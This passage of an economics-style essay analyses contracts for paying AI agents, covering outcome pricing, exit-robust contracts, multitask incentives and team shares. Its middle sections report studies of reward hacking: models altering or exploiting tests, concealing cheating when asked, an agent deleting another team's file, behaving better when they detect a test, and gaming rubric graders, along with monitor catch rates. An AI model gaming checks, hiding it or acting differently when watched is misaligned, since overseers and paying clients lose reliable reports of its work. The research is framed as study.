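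They also used conversations that GPT-4 had graded from 1 to 10, and considered only contracts that never pay less for a higher score. The table gives payments in dollars per million tokens.

| Aim of the contract | Expected payment, costs known | Maximum payment, costs known | Expected payment, only *b* known | Maximum payment, only *b* known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected payment | 4.19 | 10.60 | 4.82 | 12.20 |
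| Lowest maximum payment | 4.73 | 6.16 | 5.48 | 6.63 |

Uncertainty about costs raises the lowest expected payment by 15%. Saig and colleagues report that the lowest maximum payment rises by 1.7%, but their figures of 6.16 and 6.63 imply 7.6%. The contract in the bottom row pays nothing for the worst scores, a base payment for most of the others and a bonus for the best. A strict threshold would be simpler but would need a higher maximum payment.

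The models in these tests date from 2023, so the dollar amounts are of little use now. The more lasting finding is that payment depends on the gap between the models' pass rates, not on how hard the task is. The easier set of programming problems needed the higher payment because the pass rates were closer together.

This can make the best model a bad purchase. Suppose a fix is worth $200, the small model succeeds 78% of the time at a cost of $1, and the large model succeeds 80% of the time at a cost of $2. The large model creates more welfare, $158 against $155. But to make the provider choose it, the principal must pay $50 for each success and keeps only $120 on average. If the principal accepts the small model, it only has to cover the $1 cost and keeps $155. Saig and colleagues assume the principal wants the best model and suggest comparing the contracts for different models as a further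 step. In a case like this one, that comparison matters far more than the shape of the contract.

### How companies price AI agents in 2026

*From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) records the prices that AI companies published on their websites in mid-September 2026. The main sample covered 52 products from the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent AI companies. Twenty-three had no public price. The table shows the main pricing method for the other 29.

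| Main pricing method | Products |
|---|---|
| Subscription with a usage limit | 16 |
| Payment for measured use | 7 |
| Credits bought in advance | 2 |
| Price per user plus charges for extra use | 2 |
| Flat price per user | 1 |
| Payment by outcome | 1 |

OpenAI and Anthropic charge developers per token and deduct the charges from a prepaid balance. Both also sell subscriptions to consumers. Microsoft charges $18 to $32 per user per month for office software that includes its Copilot assistant.

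A flat subscription reverses the provider's incentive to make answers longer. Once the customer has paid, each extra token costs the provider money, so the provider gains from giving shorter answers and using cheaper models. Many companies set the usage limit in credits, and Gupta points out that this lets them change how much work a credit buys without changing the advertised price.

Payment by outcome is still rare as the main method. The only product in the table that uses it is from Sierra, which makes customer-service agents. Gupta found three others in a separate, hand-picked group, and they also handle customer service. One of them, Salesforce's Agentforce, charges per conversation, which isn't really payment by outcome because a conversation can end without the customer getting an answer. Payment by outcome may be more common as one option among several. Rike and Buchanan (2026),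 in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products used it, up from 18% six months earlier.

The best-known example is Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom. Fin costs $0.99 per resolved case, with a minimum of 50 cases a month. If Intercom charged per user instead, it would earn less when Fin worked well. According to the investment firm Activant Capital, Intercom's head of pricing gave the example of a support team that shrinks from 1,000 people to 200 because of Fin, leaving fewer users to charge for just as Fin creates the most value.

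Fin's price closely resembles the contract that theory recommends when a task either succeeds or fails and failure is worth nothing. But in the theory the customer sets the price, just high enough to make the better model worthwhile for the provider, whereas Intercom sets Fin's price itself. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen warn that if a few companies come to dominate the market, only customers with enough bargaining power will be able to negotiate payment by outcome. Intercom's early pricing doesn't fit the model either. Rike and Buchanan report that it charged $0.99 per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21. Its chief executive says that Fin has since reached the profit margins usual for software.

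Larger providers are starting to offer similar terms. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that some major customers can now pay OpenAI only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support request. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, expects corporate technology teams to pay more attention to such pricing within a year (Chang 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*). Taylor also co-founded Sierra, so he is partly making a forecast about his own business.

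### The case for paying by outcome

Bu and Ma argued in a 2026 position paper that the pricing of AI agents should depend more on outcomes. In Sreenivas and Larson's summary, Bu and Ma claim that payment per token gives the agent too little reason to make an effort the customer can't see, and pulls its aims away from the customer's. Both models above support this in principle. The objections concern how to measure an outcome and who bears the risk.

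Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that AI often does the evaluation too, and that evaluation is noisy and costly. Random errors are manageable. Suppose an evaluator wrongly judges one patch in ten, whichever model wrote it. In the example above, the large model's pass rate falls from 80% to 74% and the small model's stays at 50%. The expected payment needed to get the large model then rises from 5.33 to 6.17, or about 16%. Errors the provider can cause deliberately are more serious, because it can collect the payment without doing the work.

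Even "resolved" is hard to define. Activant Capital reports that Intercom charges for a resolution only when the customer confirms the problem is solved. A blog post, *HR AI Vendors Want Outcome Pricing. CFOs Want Refund Rights* (2026), gives a more detailed account of the terms on Intercom's price page, under which a case also counts as resolved if the customer doesn't ask for more help. If that account is right, Intercom can charge for a customer who gave up. *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice*, a newsletter article that examines three companies' prices, concludes that agreeing on evidence of a resolution is much harder than naming resolution as the outcome.

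Outside customer service, the real result may come much later. HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, moved to charging $1.00 for each sales lead its agent recommends contacting, though the lead may never buy anything. The blog post gives a similar case, in which a recruiting agent marks a candidate as qualified but the candidate then fails a required check or never turns up. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *AI Agents and Consulting Service Pricing*, expect clients to know even less about the work behind their bill when consultants first use AI internally, but expect outcomes to become easier to measure once AI agents are part of the client's own operations.

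Dalmia (2026), in *A Commodity Indexed Pricing Framework for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that pure outcome pricing exposes providers to potentially catastrophic computing costs. This seems overstated for a provider with thousands of similar tasks, because expensive cases average out. It is more convincing for a small provider, or when the price of computing rises for every task at once. Dalmia proposes a price with three parts: one that follows infrastructure costs, one linked to the value of the result, and one that is fixed. The fixed part would reduce the provider's risk but wouldn't improve its work. In Sreenivas and Larson's model, adding a fixed payment to a share changes neither which language model the provider runs nor how many tokens it uses.

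Customers face the opposite risk, of paying for a result that later proves defective. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) combines payment by outcome with liability for defects. If that liability can exceed the fee, the provider may end up owing the customer money, which the limited-liability rule in the standard model forbids. A customer could get some of the same protection without breaking that rule by holding back part of the fee until the patch has run for a month without trouble.

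## When do simple contracts fail with AI agents?

The contracts above assume that the customer stays for an agreed number of tasks and that the score measures what the customer wants. But customers of AI companies can usually cancel at any time, and a score such as a test result leaves out much of what makes work useful. In either case, a simple contract can reward the cheaper model or the worse job.

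### A client who can leave at any time

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies a provider that has promised an expensive model but could secretly run a cheap one. Each task either passes or fails. It passes with probability *p* under the expensive model, which costs *c*_H per task, and with a lower probability *q* under the cheap model, which costs *c*_L. The client sees the results and may leave after any task.

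Suppose the client pays a fixed price for each pass and leaves after the first one, as someone who wants a single theorem proved would. The provider then receives the price exactly once, whichever model it runs, so its choice affects only its costs. The expensive model needs 1/*p* attempts on average to reach a pass, which costs *c*_H/*p*, and the cheap model's attempts cost *c*_L/*q*. The provider therefore prefers the expensive model only if

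*p*/*q* ≥ *c*_H/*c*_L.

The price doesn't appear in this condition, so the client can't solve the problem by paying more.

Velasevic and colleagues take real numbers from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of how well AI agents perform and what they cost. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of its 50 programming tasks for $27.03 in total, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% for $8.05. Opus succeeded 1.22 times as often but cost about 3.36 times as much, so the provider would run Sonnet. Each solved task would cost the provider about 32 cents with Sonnet, compared with 89 cents with Opus.

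This client may not have lost much. It gets one pass at the agreed price with either model, and Sonnet needs 2 attempts on average while Opus needs 1.64. The client is worse off only if failed attempts waste its time, or if an Opus pass is better in some way that the test doesn't measure. The result also depends on which two models are compared. At the leaderboard's "high" setting, Sonnet 4.5 solved 72% of the tasks for $9.28 and Sonnet 3.7 solved 54% for $7.78. The success ratio, 1.33, is higher than the cost ratio, 1.19, so a client who leaves after the first pass can safely pay per pass.

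When the client is sure to stay for a fixed number of tasks, the contract with the lowest expected payment pays one sum if every task passes and nothing otherwise, because an unbroken run is the strongest evidence that the provider used the better model. This contract fails if the client leaves after the first failure. The record then always ends in a failure, so the provider is never paid and loses less by using the cheap model. The expensive model lasts 1/(1 − *p*) tasks on average and loses *c*_H/(1 − *p*). The cheap model loses *c*_L/(1 − *q*), which is always less because it costs less per task and fails sooner. With the leaderboard figures, the provider would lose about $1.39 with Opus and $0.32 with Sonnet.

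Limiting the length of the contract doesn't remove the problem. In an example from the paper's appendix, the client stays for at most two tasks. The promised model passes three times in four and costs the provider 1 per task, while the cheap model passes one time in four and costs nothing. The client pays 2 if it leaves after one task and that task passed, and 4 if it leaves after two tasks and both passed. These payments are just large enough to make the provider use the promised model when it knows how long the client will stay. But if the client leaves when the first task passes and stays for the second when it fails, the provider earns 0.5 on average with the cheap model and 0.25 with the promised one.

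### One fixed sum for a good enough record

Velasevic and colleagues instead propose a contract that pays the provider a fixed sum, *B*, if the results up to the client's exit are at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheap one, and nothing otherwise. Equivalently, the provider is paid if the record's likelihood ratio, *M*, is at most 1, where *M* is this time the cheap model's probability divided by the promised model's.

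In the two-task example, each pass divides *M* by 3 and each failure multiplies it by 3. The client therefore pays if at least half of the tasks passed, and the smallest payment that works is 4. The table shows the provider's expected profit under each contract.

| When the client leaves | Unbroken run, promised model | Unbroken run, cheap model | Fixed sum, promised model | Fixed sum, cheap model |
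|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one task | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| After two tasks | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| After a pass, or after two tasks | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| After a failure, or after two tasks | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

With the fixed sum, the provider never does better by running the cheap model, whenever the client leaves. In general the smallest such sum is

*B* = the maximum over exit rules τ of [*C*_H(τ) − *C*_L(τ)] / *d*(τ).

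Here *C*_H(τ) and *C*_L(τ) are the expected total costs of the two models until the client leaves under the rule τ. The denominator, *d*(τ), is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of records. It is 0 if the record gives no way to tell the models apart and 1 if it always identifies the model. The sum must cover the extra cost of the promised model divided by *d*(τ), for the exit rule that makes this ratio largest. When the leaving date is known, the formula reduces to the one Saig and colleagues used for paying by score, with *d* in place of TP − FP.

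Suppose a client of the Opus provider will certainly stay for 25 tasks, over which Opus costs $9.49 more than Sonnet. The client pays a sum if at least 14 tasks pass, which happens about 77% of the time with Opus and 35% with Sonnet. To make up for the extra cost of Opus, the sum must be at least $9.49 divided by the gap of 42 percentage points, or about $23. If the client may leave earlier, the required sum can only go up.

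Payment per pass can't always make the promised model the better choice. In the two-task example, a price of 2.5 per pass works for every exit rule. But if the client may stay for up to seven tasks, for some exit rules no price works. For example, if the client leaves as soon as at least half of its tasks have passed, it stays for an average of 4.4 tasks with the cheap model and only 1.4 with the promised model. The cheap model therefore gets slightly more passes on average, 1.11 against 1.08, and costs less. A fixed sum of about 9.8 still makes the promised model the better choice. This contract is as simple in form as the ones it replaces, but it isn't linear, and the client must know both models' pass rates and costs to set the sum.

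Another problem with the fixed sum is that a client who leaves after one passed task owes as much as one who stays to the end. And because *d* can't exceed 1, the sum must cover the promised model's entire extra cost over the longest possible stay, so a service with no end date would need an unlimited sum. The theorem minimises the largest payment the client might have to make. When Velasevic and colleagues minimised the average payment instead, the best contract no longer paid the same amount for every good record.

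The contract may be harsh on an honest provider. With the Opus figures, *M* rises above 1 as soon as either of the first two tasks fails, which happens 63% of the time. A client who leaves at that moment pays nothing. The theorem guarantees that the provider does better with the promised model than with the cheap one, but not that it makes a profit.

The client can be more lenient by paying whenever *M* is at most 1/ε, for some ε below 1. An honest provider then has at most an ε chance of going unpaid, whatever the client's exit rule. But the client can't be very lenient if it is free to leave after one task. For the Opus and Sonnet pair, a single failure multiplies *M* by 1.28. If 1/ε were at least 1.28, a client that left after one task would always pay, and the provider would have no reason to run Opus. So ε must stay above 0.78, and an honest provider's guaranteed chance of payment is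 at most 22%. Letting the client leave only at the end of each month would help, because a month of results is much stronger evidence than a single result.

### When the client knows only the announced quality

Velasevic and colleagues also describe an audit for a client who knows nothing about the models except a quality level announced by the provider, *s*₀, such as a pass rate of 61%. The auditor starts with a score *E* of 1 and picks a stake λ before each task. After the result *s*, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the auditor multiplies *E* by

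1 + λ(*s*₀ − *s*).

Passes lower the score *E* and failures raise it, as if the auditor were betting against the provider's announcement and *E* were the auditor's money. If the provider maintains the announced level, the bets don't make money on average, so the chance that *E* ever exceeds 1/ε is at most ε. When the client leaves, it pays the fixed sum if *E* is at or below the cutoff.

With a stake of 0.46, a pass multiplies *E* by 0.82 and a failure by 1.28. These are the likelihood ratios for Opus and Sonnet, so the audit gives the same verdicts as the full contract. But finding that stake requires Sonnet's pass rate. According to the paper's appendix, calculating the sum also still requires the pass rates and costs of both models. Someone who knows only the announced level can therefore check whether the client owes the sum, but not whether the sum is large enough to discourage use of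 the cheap model.

In calculations with the leaderboard data, stakes near 0.46 needed a sum only slightly larger than the full contract's over 25 tasks. Velasevic and colleagues also designed a contract to secure the use of Sonnet 4.5 over Sonnet 3.7, and it made Sonnet 4.5 more profitable than every other Claude model on the leaderboard as well. In an artificial example, however, they found that a contract designed against one alternative can fail to deter the use of another model that is both less accurate and more expensive.

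No provider faced these contracts, and the costs are the prices developers pay, which include the provider's margin. If the 50 tasks are a random sample, the 11-point gap in pass rates between Opus and Sonnet has a standard error of about 10 points. A client that overestimated the gap would set the sum too low. The tasks also come from a larger benchmark that, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen some of the material in training. Pass rates on it may therefore be a poor guide to how often a model would pass on a client's own code.

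### Paying for only part of the job

So far we have assumed that a pass means the client got what it wanted. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examine what happens when a measure covers only some of the agent's duties. Their leading example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics could be right to prefer a fixed wage.

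Suppose an agent divides its effort between passing tests and keeping the code readable, and the principal can measure only the effort spent on tests. Each unit of effort is worth 2 to the principal if spent on tests and 4 if spent on readability. Without a bonus, the agent puts 4 units into each, perhaps from professional pride. Because both tasks need the agent's attention, it takes 1 unit away from readability for every 2 it adds to passing tests.

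| Payment per unit of test effort | Effort on tests | Effort on readability | Value to the principal | Agent's extra cost | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 24 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 24 | 6 | 18 |

(With *t*₁ for effort on tests and *t*₂ for effort on readability, the cost function is ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + ½*t*₁*t*₂ − 6(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + 24.)

The bonus makes the agent pass more tests, but the principal loses as much in readability as it gains from the extra passes, so the agent's extra work produces no net benefit. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the two sides can use a fixed fee to divide the welfare between them, so the best bonus is the one that maximises welfare, and here that means no bonus.

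When the measurement is exact, their formula for the best payment per unit is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂.

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of an extra unit of measured and unmeasured effort, and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. In the example, the best payment is 2 − 4 × ½ = 0. If readability were worth 3 per unit, the best payment would be 0.5, a quarter of what the measured effort is worth. If it were worth 5, the payment would be −0.5, so the principal should charge the agent for passing tests. If working on one task made the other easier, the best payment would be above 2.

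They reach a stronger conclusion when the unmeasured part of the job is essential and both parts draw on the same limited attention. Their example is a contractor renovating a home. The owner can't measure the contractor's care or helpful advice, but anyone can check the finishing date. Any bonus for finishing on time draws all of the contractor's attention to speed, so a fixed wage is the best linear contract, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

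This argument assumes that the agent will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom justify this by supposing that people enjoy their jobs up to a point. But a fixed fee, like a flat subscription, gives an AI provider a reason to run its cheapest model. The case for weak incentives is therefore much stronger for an agent with good habits from training than for the company that runs it. The model in Malenfant's experiment that checked for danger even at a loss is one such agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers, and restricting what an agent may do when its performance is hard to measure.

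If the principal could measure readability too, it could pay 2 for each unit of test effort and 4 for each unit of readability effort. The agent would then put 4 units into tests and 8 into readability, and welfare would rise from 24 to 32. Adding a second measure of the first task, such as a larger set of tests, would not produce this gain.

### Models that pass tests without doing the task

AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for when a system raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. People do this too. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave students answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own performance rating.

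*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the behaviour by changing the tests in two sets of programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. The models were told to follow the instructions, so they could pass only by cheating. On realistic tasks involving several files, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other and 76% when a single test was wrong. On short, self-contained problems with a single wrong test, it passed only 2.9% of the time. These rates show what a model may do when it can't find an honest solution, not how often it cheats when one exists. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested newer coding models on solvable problems, and nearly all of them sometimes tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems.

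Zhong and colleagues found that fairly simple changes to the conditions could reduce cheating a great deal:

- On the short problems with contradictory tests, the strictest wording of the instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but another OpenAI model, o3, still cheated 33% of the time.
- Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, though the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.
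- Allowing models to stop and report a faulty task cut GPT-5's rate on the realistic tasks from 54% to 9%. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.
- Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

None of these changes altered what a pass was worth, so a customer who pays for passing tests could adopt most of them without changing the price.

More recent results vary widely between models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five models in a UK AI Security Institute study had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. In December, the AI safety company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat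 Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One of the scenarios is a simple example of the multitask problem. An agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. The space it freed was easy to measure, and the other team's work wasn't part of the score.

The rates may be low partly because models recognise that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one test environment, and in 7% with an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. The results come from a few days' work on one environment, and the author calls them very tentative. If the results hold more widely,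 a customer can't assume that a model will behave as well in ordinary use as it did in a published test.

Better tests help, but they don't fully solve the problem. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that developers can remove obvious shortcuts before training starts, but that models may find others nobody anticipated as they improve. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests written to check one particular change to a program can reject other valid solutions. A provider whose pay depends on such a test can lose money on good work, which makes it more tempting to focus on passing the test.

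How much a provider gains by faking a pass depends on the form of the contract. Over 25 tasks with the Opus and Sonnet figures, a fixed-sum contract pays $23 only if the provider reaches 14 passes, so a provider with 13 would gain the full $23 by faking one more. A contract that paid for each pass would have to offer about $3.45 per pass to secure Opus, and a faked pass would gain the provider only that amount. It would also cost the client about $53 on average, three times the average cost of the fixed-sum contract. The fixed-sum contract best handles a client's freedom to leave, but it can make cheating more tempting for a provider just below the threshold.

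### Do more criteria help?

Many tasks have no test that a program can run, so developers often train models with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each question. Another language model, the grader, decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the combined weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, so it is a linear contract over many measures instead of one.

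Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong grader. A panel of three leading models then checked the grading. The main measure was how often all three rejected a criterion that the grader had newly credited since the previous check. With the weak grader, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A better grader therefore removes much of the problem but costs considerably more to run.

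Even when the grading was accurate, the rubric itself was a second problem. On the medical questions, judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

| Quality of the answer | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
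| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

This closely matches the multitask argument. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. It's easy to list what a good answer should mention, but impossible to list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. Training raised the share of "contains" criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

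Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once and acknowledge that these patterns don't prove a cause. All the judges were also language models, which may overlook the same problems as the graders. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the strong grader kept improving. But HealthBench also gives 76% of its weight to criteria that reward a response for including something, so it may miss the same decline.

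A second check on how the model reached its answer could catch some of what a test misses. When Zhong and colleagues had language models look for cheating in their programming experiments, the monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the realistic ones, which are closer to the work customers would pay for.

Others have tried to make rubrics themselves harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the list keeps changing. This raised the scores a stronger judge gave the model by up to 3% on one set of unfamiliar questions and 7% on another. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best.

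Dropping criteria at random would do little in a payment contract. The expected payment for any given answer would stay about the same, so a provider that maximises expected profit would have no reason to change what it does. A provider would respond to a change in the weights, such as a larger deduction for false claims, but only if the grader could recognise a false claim.

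## What changes when many agents share the work?

The contracts so far pay only one agent. But one provider's model may find a bug, another's may write the patch and a third's may test it. If the principal can judge each piece of work separately, it can give each provider its own contract. If it learns only whether the finished software works, each provider's pay also depends on what the others do.

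### The least share that makes an agent work

Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Contracts*, use a model in which each agent *i* chooses whether to work, at a cost *cᵢ*. If the agents in a set *S* work, the project succeeds with probability *f*(*S*). Success is worth 1 to the principal and failure is worth 0. The principal sees only whether the project succeeded, and it promises agent *i* a share α*ᵢ* of the value of success. Its expected payoff is *f*(*S*) times the fraction left after all the shares.

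An agent that works expects α*ᵢf*(*S*) − *cᵢ*. If it stops while the others carry on, it still receives its share whenever they succeed without it, so it expects α*ᵢf*(*S* without *i*). It therefore works only if

α*ᵢ* ≥ *cᵢ* / [*f*(*S*) − *f*(*S* without *i*)].

The denominator is the agent's marginal contribution, the amount by which its work raises the chance of success. Suppose each agent independently has a 50% chance of fixing a bug, at a cost of 0.04, and one fix is enough.

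| Agents at work | Chance of success | Marginal contribution of each | Least share for each | All shares together | Principal's payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 8% | 8% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.25 | 16% | 32% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.125 | 32% | 96% | 0.035 | 0.755 |

The third agent adds 0.125 to the expected result and costs only 0.04, so it raises welfare. But it also halves each agent's marginal contribution, because the others will probably fix the bug anyway. Each agent then needs twice the share it would need in a team of two, so the principal does best with two agents.

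Splitting a job among providers itself costs the principal money. If one provider made both attempts, a 16% share would be enough, because the same share rewards each attempt, and the principal would keep 0.63 instead of 0.51. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which splitting costs more even though contributions simply add up. In that example, the principal gives up half of the result to get two actions from one agent, but nearly all of it to get two equally useful actions from different agents. A principal therefore needs a good reason to use several providers, such as a difference in skills.

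The formula also explains a limit in Malenfant's experiment. An agent there needed a share of at least 0.35 + *k* for an effort that cost *k*, so two agents would need 0.70 + 2*k*, which exceeds the whole reward when *k* is above 0.15. When models played both roles, teams of Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 93% of the time if the effort was free and never at a cost of 0.40. Teams of Fable 5 never succeeded at any cost, although their members made the effort 56% of the time when it was free. Success required both agents to choose correctly, so one agent's effort could easily be wasted.

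### Finding a good team

Once the principal has chosen a team, the formula gives the shares. Choosing the team is harder, because 30 candidates can form more than a billion teams. Dütting and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding the best team is NP-hard even when the agents' contributions add up. In that case, though, a fast algorithm can get as close to the best payoff as the principal likes.

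Their main result covers cases where each added agent contributes less as the team grows, as in the table. In these cases, a fast algorithm finds a contract that earns at least a fixed fraction of the optimal contract's payoff, however many agents there are. It requires the probability of success only for the teams it checks. Roughly, it gives each agent a price proportional to the square root of that agent's cost and looks for a team whose chance of success is high compared with its total price. It then removes members until each remaining member contributes enough to be cheap to motivate.

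The guaranteed fraction of the optimal payoff was tiny at first, but later work has made it much larger. *Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the approximation ratio from 6.128 to 2.311, which guarantees at least 43%. According to *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (2023), no fast algorithm that uses only teams' chances of success can guarantee more than 70%, unless P = NP.

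The guarantee also depends on how the agents' contributions combine. If we know only that two groups never achieve more together than the sum of what they would achieve apart, the ratio can be of order √*n* for *n* agents, whichever fast algorithm the principal uses. If agents make each other more useful, as a programmer and a tester might, no fast algorithm guarantees any constant fraction unless P = NP.

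The problem is harder when agents have several possible actions, but *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2024) still obtains a constant-factor approximation when contributions have diminishing returns. This guarantee holds for every equilibrium of the contract it computes, so it doesn't depend on the agents settling on a good one.

All these constants measure how close a contract that a computer can find comes to the best one that exists. They don't show that equal or easily explained shares do well. The computed contract may give every agent a different share, and each share depends on the difference between two success rates. Measuring a success rate of around 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 trials. If an agent raises the success rate by five percentage points but the principal estimates six, the principal will offer too small a share and the agent won't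 work.

### What equal pay costs

The best shares can look unfair. *Fair Team Contracts* (Chen, Castiglioni and Li, 2025) gives an example in which two agents each have a cost of 0.05. The first adds 50 percentage points to the chance of success and the second adds 25. The smallest shares that make effort worthwhile are therefore 10% and 20%, so the agent that contributes more earns less.

| Contract | First agent's share | Second agent's share | Principal's payoff |
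|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 10% | 20% | 0.525 |
| Best contract without envy | 13.3% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Equal pay | 20% | 20% | 0.45 |

The middle row uses a definition of envy that accounts for how a swap would change behaviour. If the agents swapped shares, the second would stop working and the chance of success would fall from 75% to 50%. The first agent would then have a larger share of a less likely success and would be no better off. Chen and colleagues prove that the best contract of this kind pays each working agent the larger of its own least share and a common minimum.

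Equal pay loses more because it must give every working agent the highest share that any of them needs. Ding, Li and Sun (2026) show in *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts* that with two agents the approximation ratio can reach 1.71 when contributions add up or have diminishing returns. They also construct a large team in which equal pay does much worse, one version of which has 1,023 agents in ten groups.

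| Group | Agents | Each agent adds to the chance of success | Least share for each | Whole group's shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 points | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2 | 5 points | 0.5% | 1% |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 points | 0.25% | 1% |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 512 | 0.02 points | 0.002% | 1% |

With separate shares, the principal can hire everyone for 10% of the result and keep 0.90. With equal pay, each new group roughly doubles the team, and every member gets the 1% that the first agent needs. The first five groups cost 31% of the result and bring the chance of success to 50%, which leaves the principal 0.345. No other choice under equal pay leaves more than about 0.35, so separate shares leave the principal about 2.6 times as much.

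Feldman and colleagues prove that with *n* agents, the worst ratio grows in proportion to log *n*/log log *n*, slowly but without limit, whether contributions simply add up or diminish. If the principal knows only that combined groups never achieve more than the sum of what they achieve separately, the ratio can be of order √*n*. When contributions diminish, envy-free contracts don't avoid the problem, because they never pay the principal more than 1.445 times as much as equal pay.

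Allowing a moderate pay gap helps much more. Ding and colleagues show that if the highest share may be up to √*n* times the lowest, the principal of a large enough team can always get at least a third of the optimal payoff. In the example, the highest share may be up to 32 times the lowest, and the principal's payoff rises from 0.35 to 0.72.

The loss from equal pay comes from differences between agents, not from the size of the team. Fifty copies of one model doing the same job all need the same share, so paying them equally loses nothing. A team with one expensive planner and hundreds of cheap checkers is closer to the bad case. Equal pay can also make the best contract easier to compute. When the agents' contributions add up, a fast algorithm finds the best equal-pay contract exactly, while no fast algorithm can do this for unrestricted shares unless P = NP. Equal pay loses this advantage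 when contributions overlap.

A principal may know more than its agents about how hard a task is, and the simplest policy is to tell them everything. *Transparency in Team Contracts* shows that this can make incentives more expensive. An agent that doesn't know the details will work if its share is worth the effort on average, but one that learns its work hardly matters this time will need a larger share. When each agent adds less as more agents work, the principal can leave such agents out, and its best possible payoff is at most 4/3 of its payoff under full openness. When agents depend on one another, leaving one out can ruin the project, and full openness can reduce the principal's payoff from positive to zero even with two agents.

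### When one agent hires another

AI agents often delegate parts of a task to other agents. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, a main agent sends a brief to a sub-agent, which works separately and returns a report. The main agent can't see the steps in between, so it can't tell a well-supported conclusion from an invented one unless the report cites its sources. Sub-agents aren't allowed to delegate any further.

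Rauba and colleagues argue that a supervising model can't solve this by reading all its sub-agents' logs, because the logs may not fit into the amount of text it can read at once, and reading everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. This argument seems weaker than they suggest, because a supervisor could read a few randomly chosen logs in full. But they also point out that written reasoning may not be the reasoning that produced the answer, and random checks don't solve that problem.

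The user at the start of a long chain of agents sees even less. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says it may be unreasonable to expect them to audit distant sub-agents. It proposes points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the user for new authority. Full liability protects the user only if whoever runs the agent can pay.

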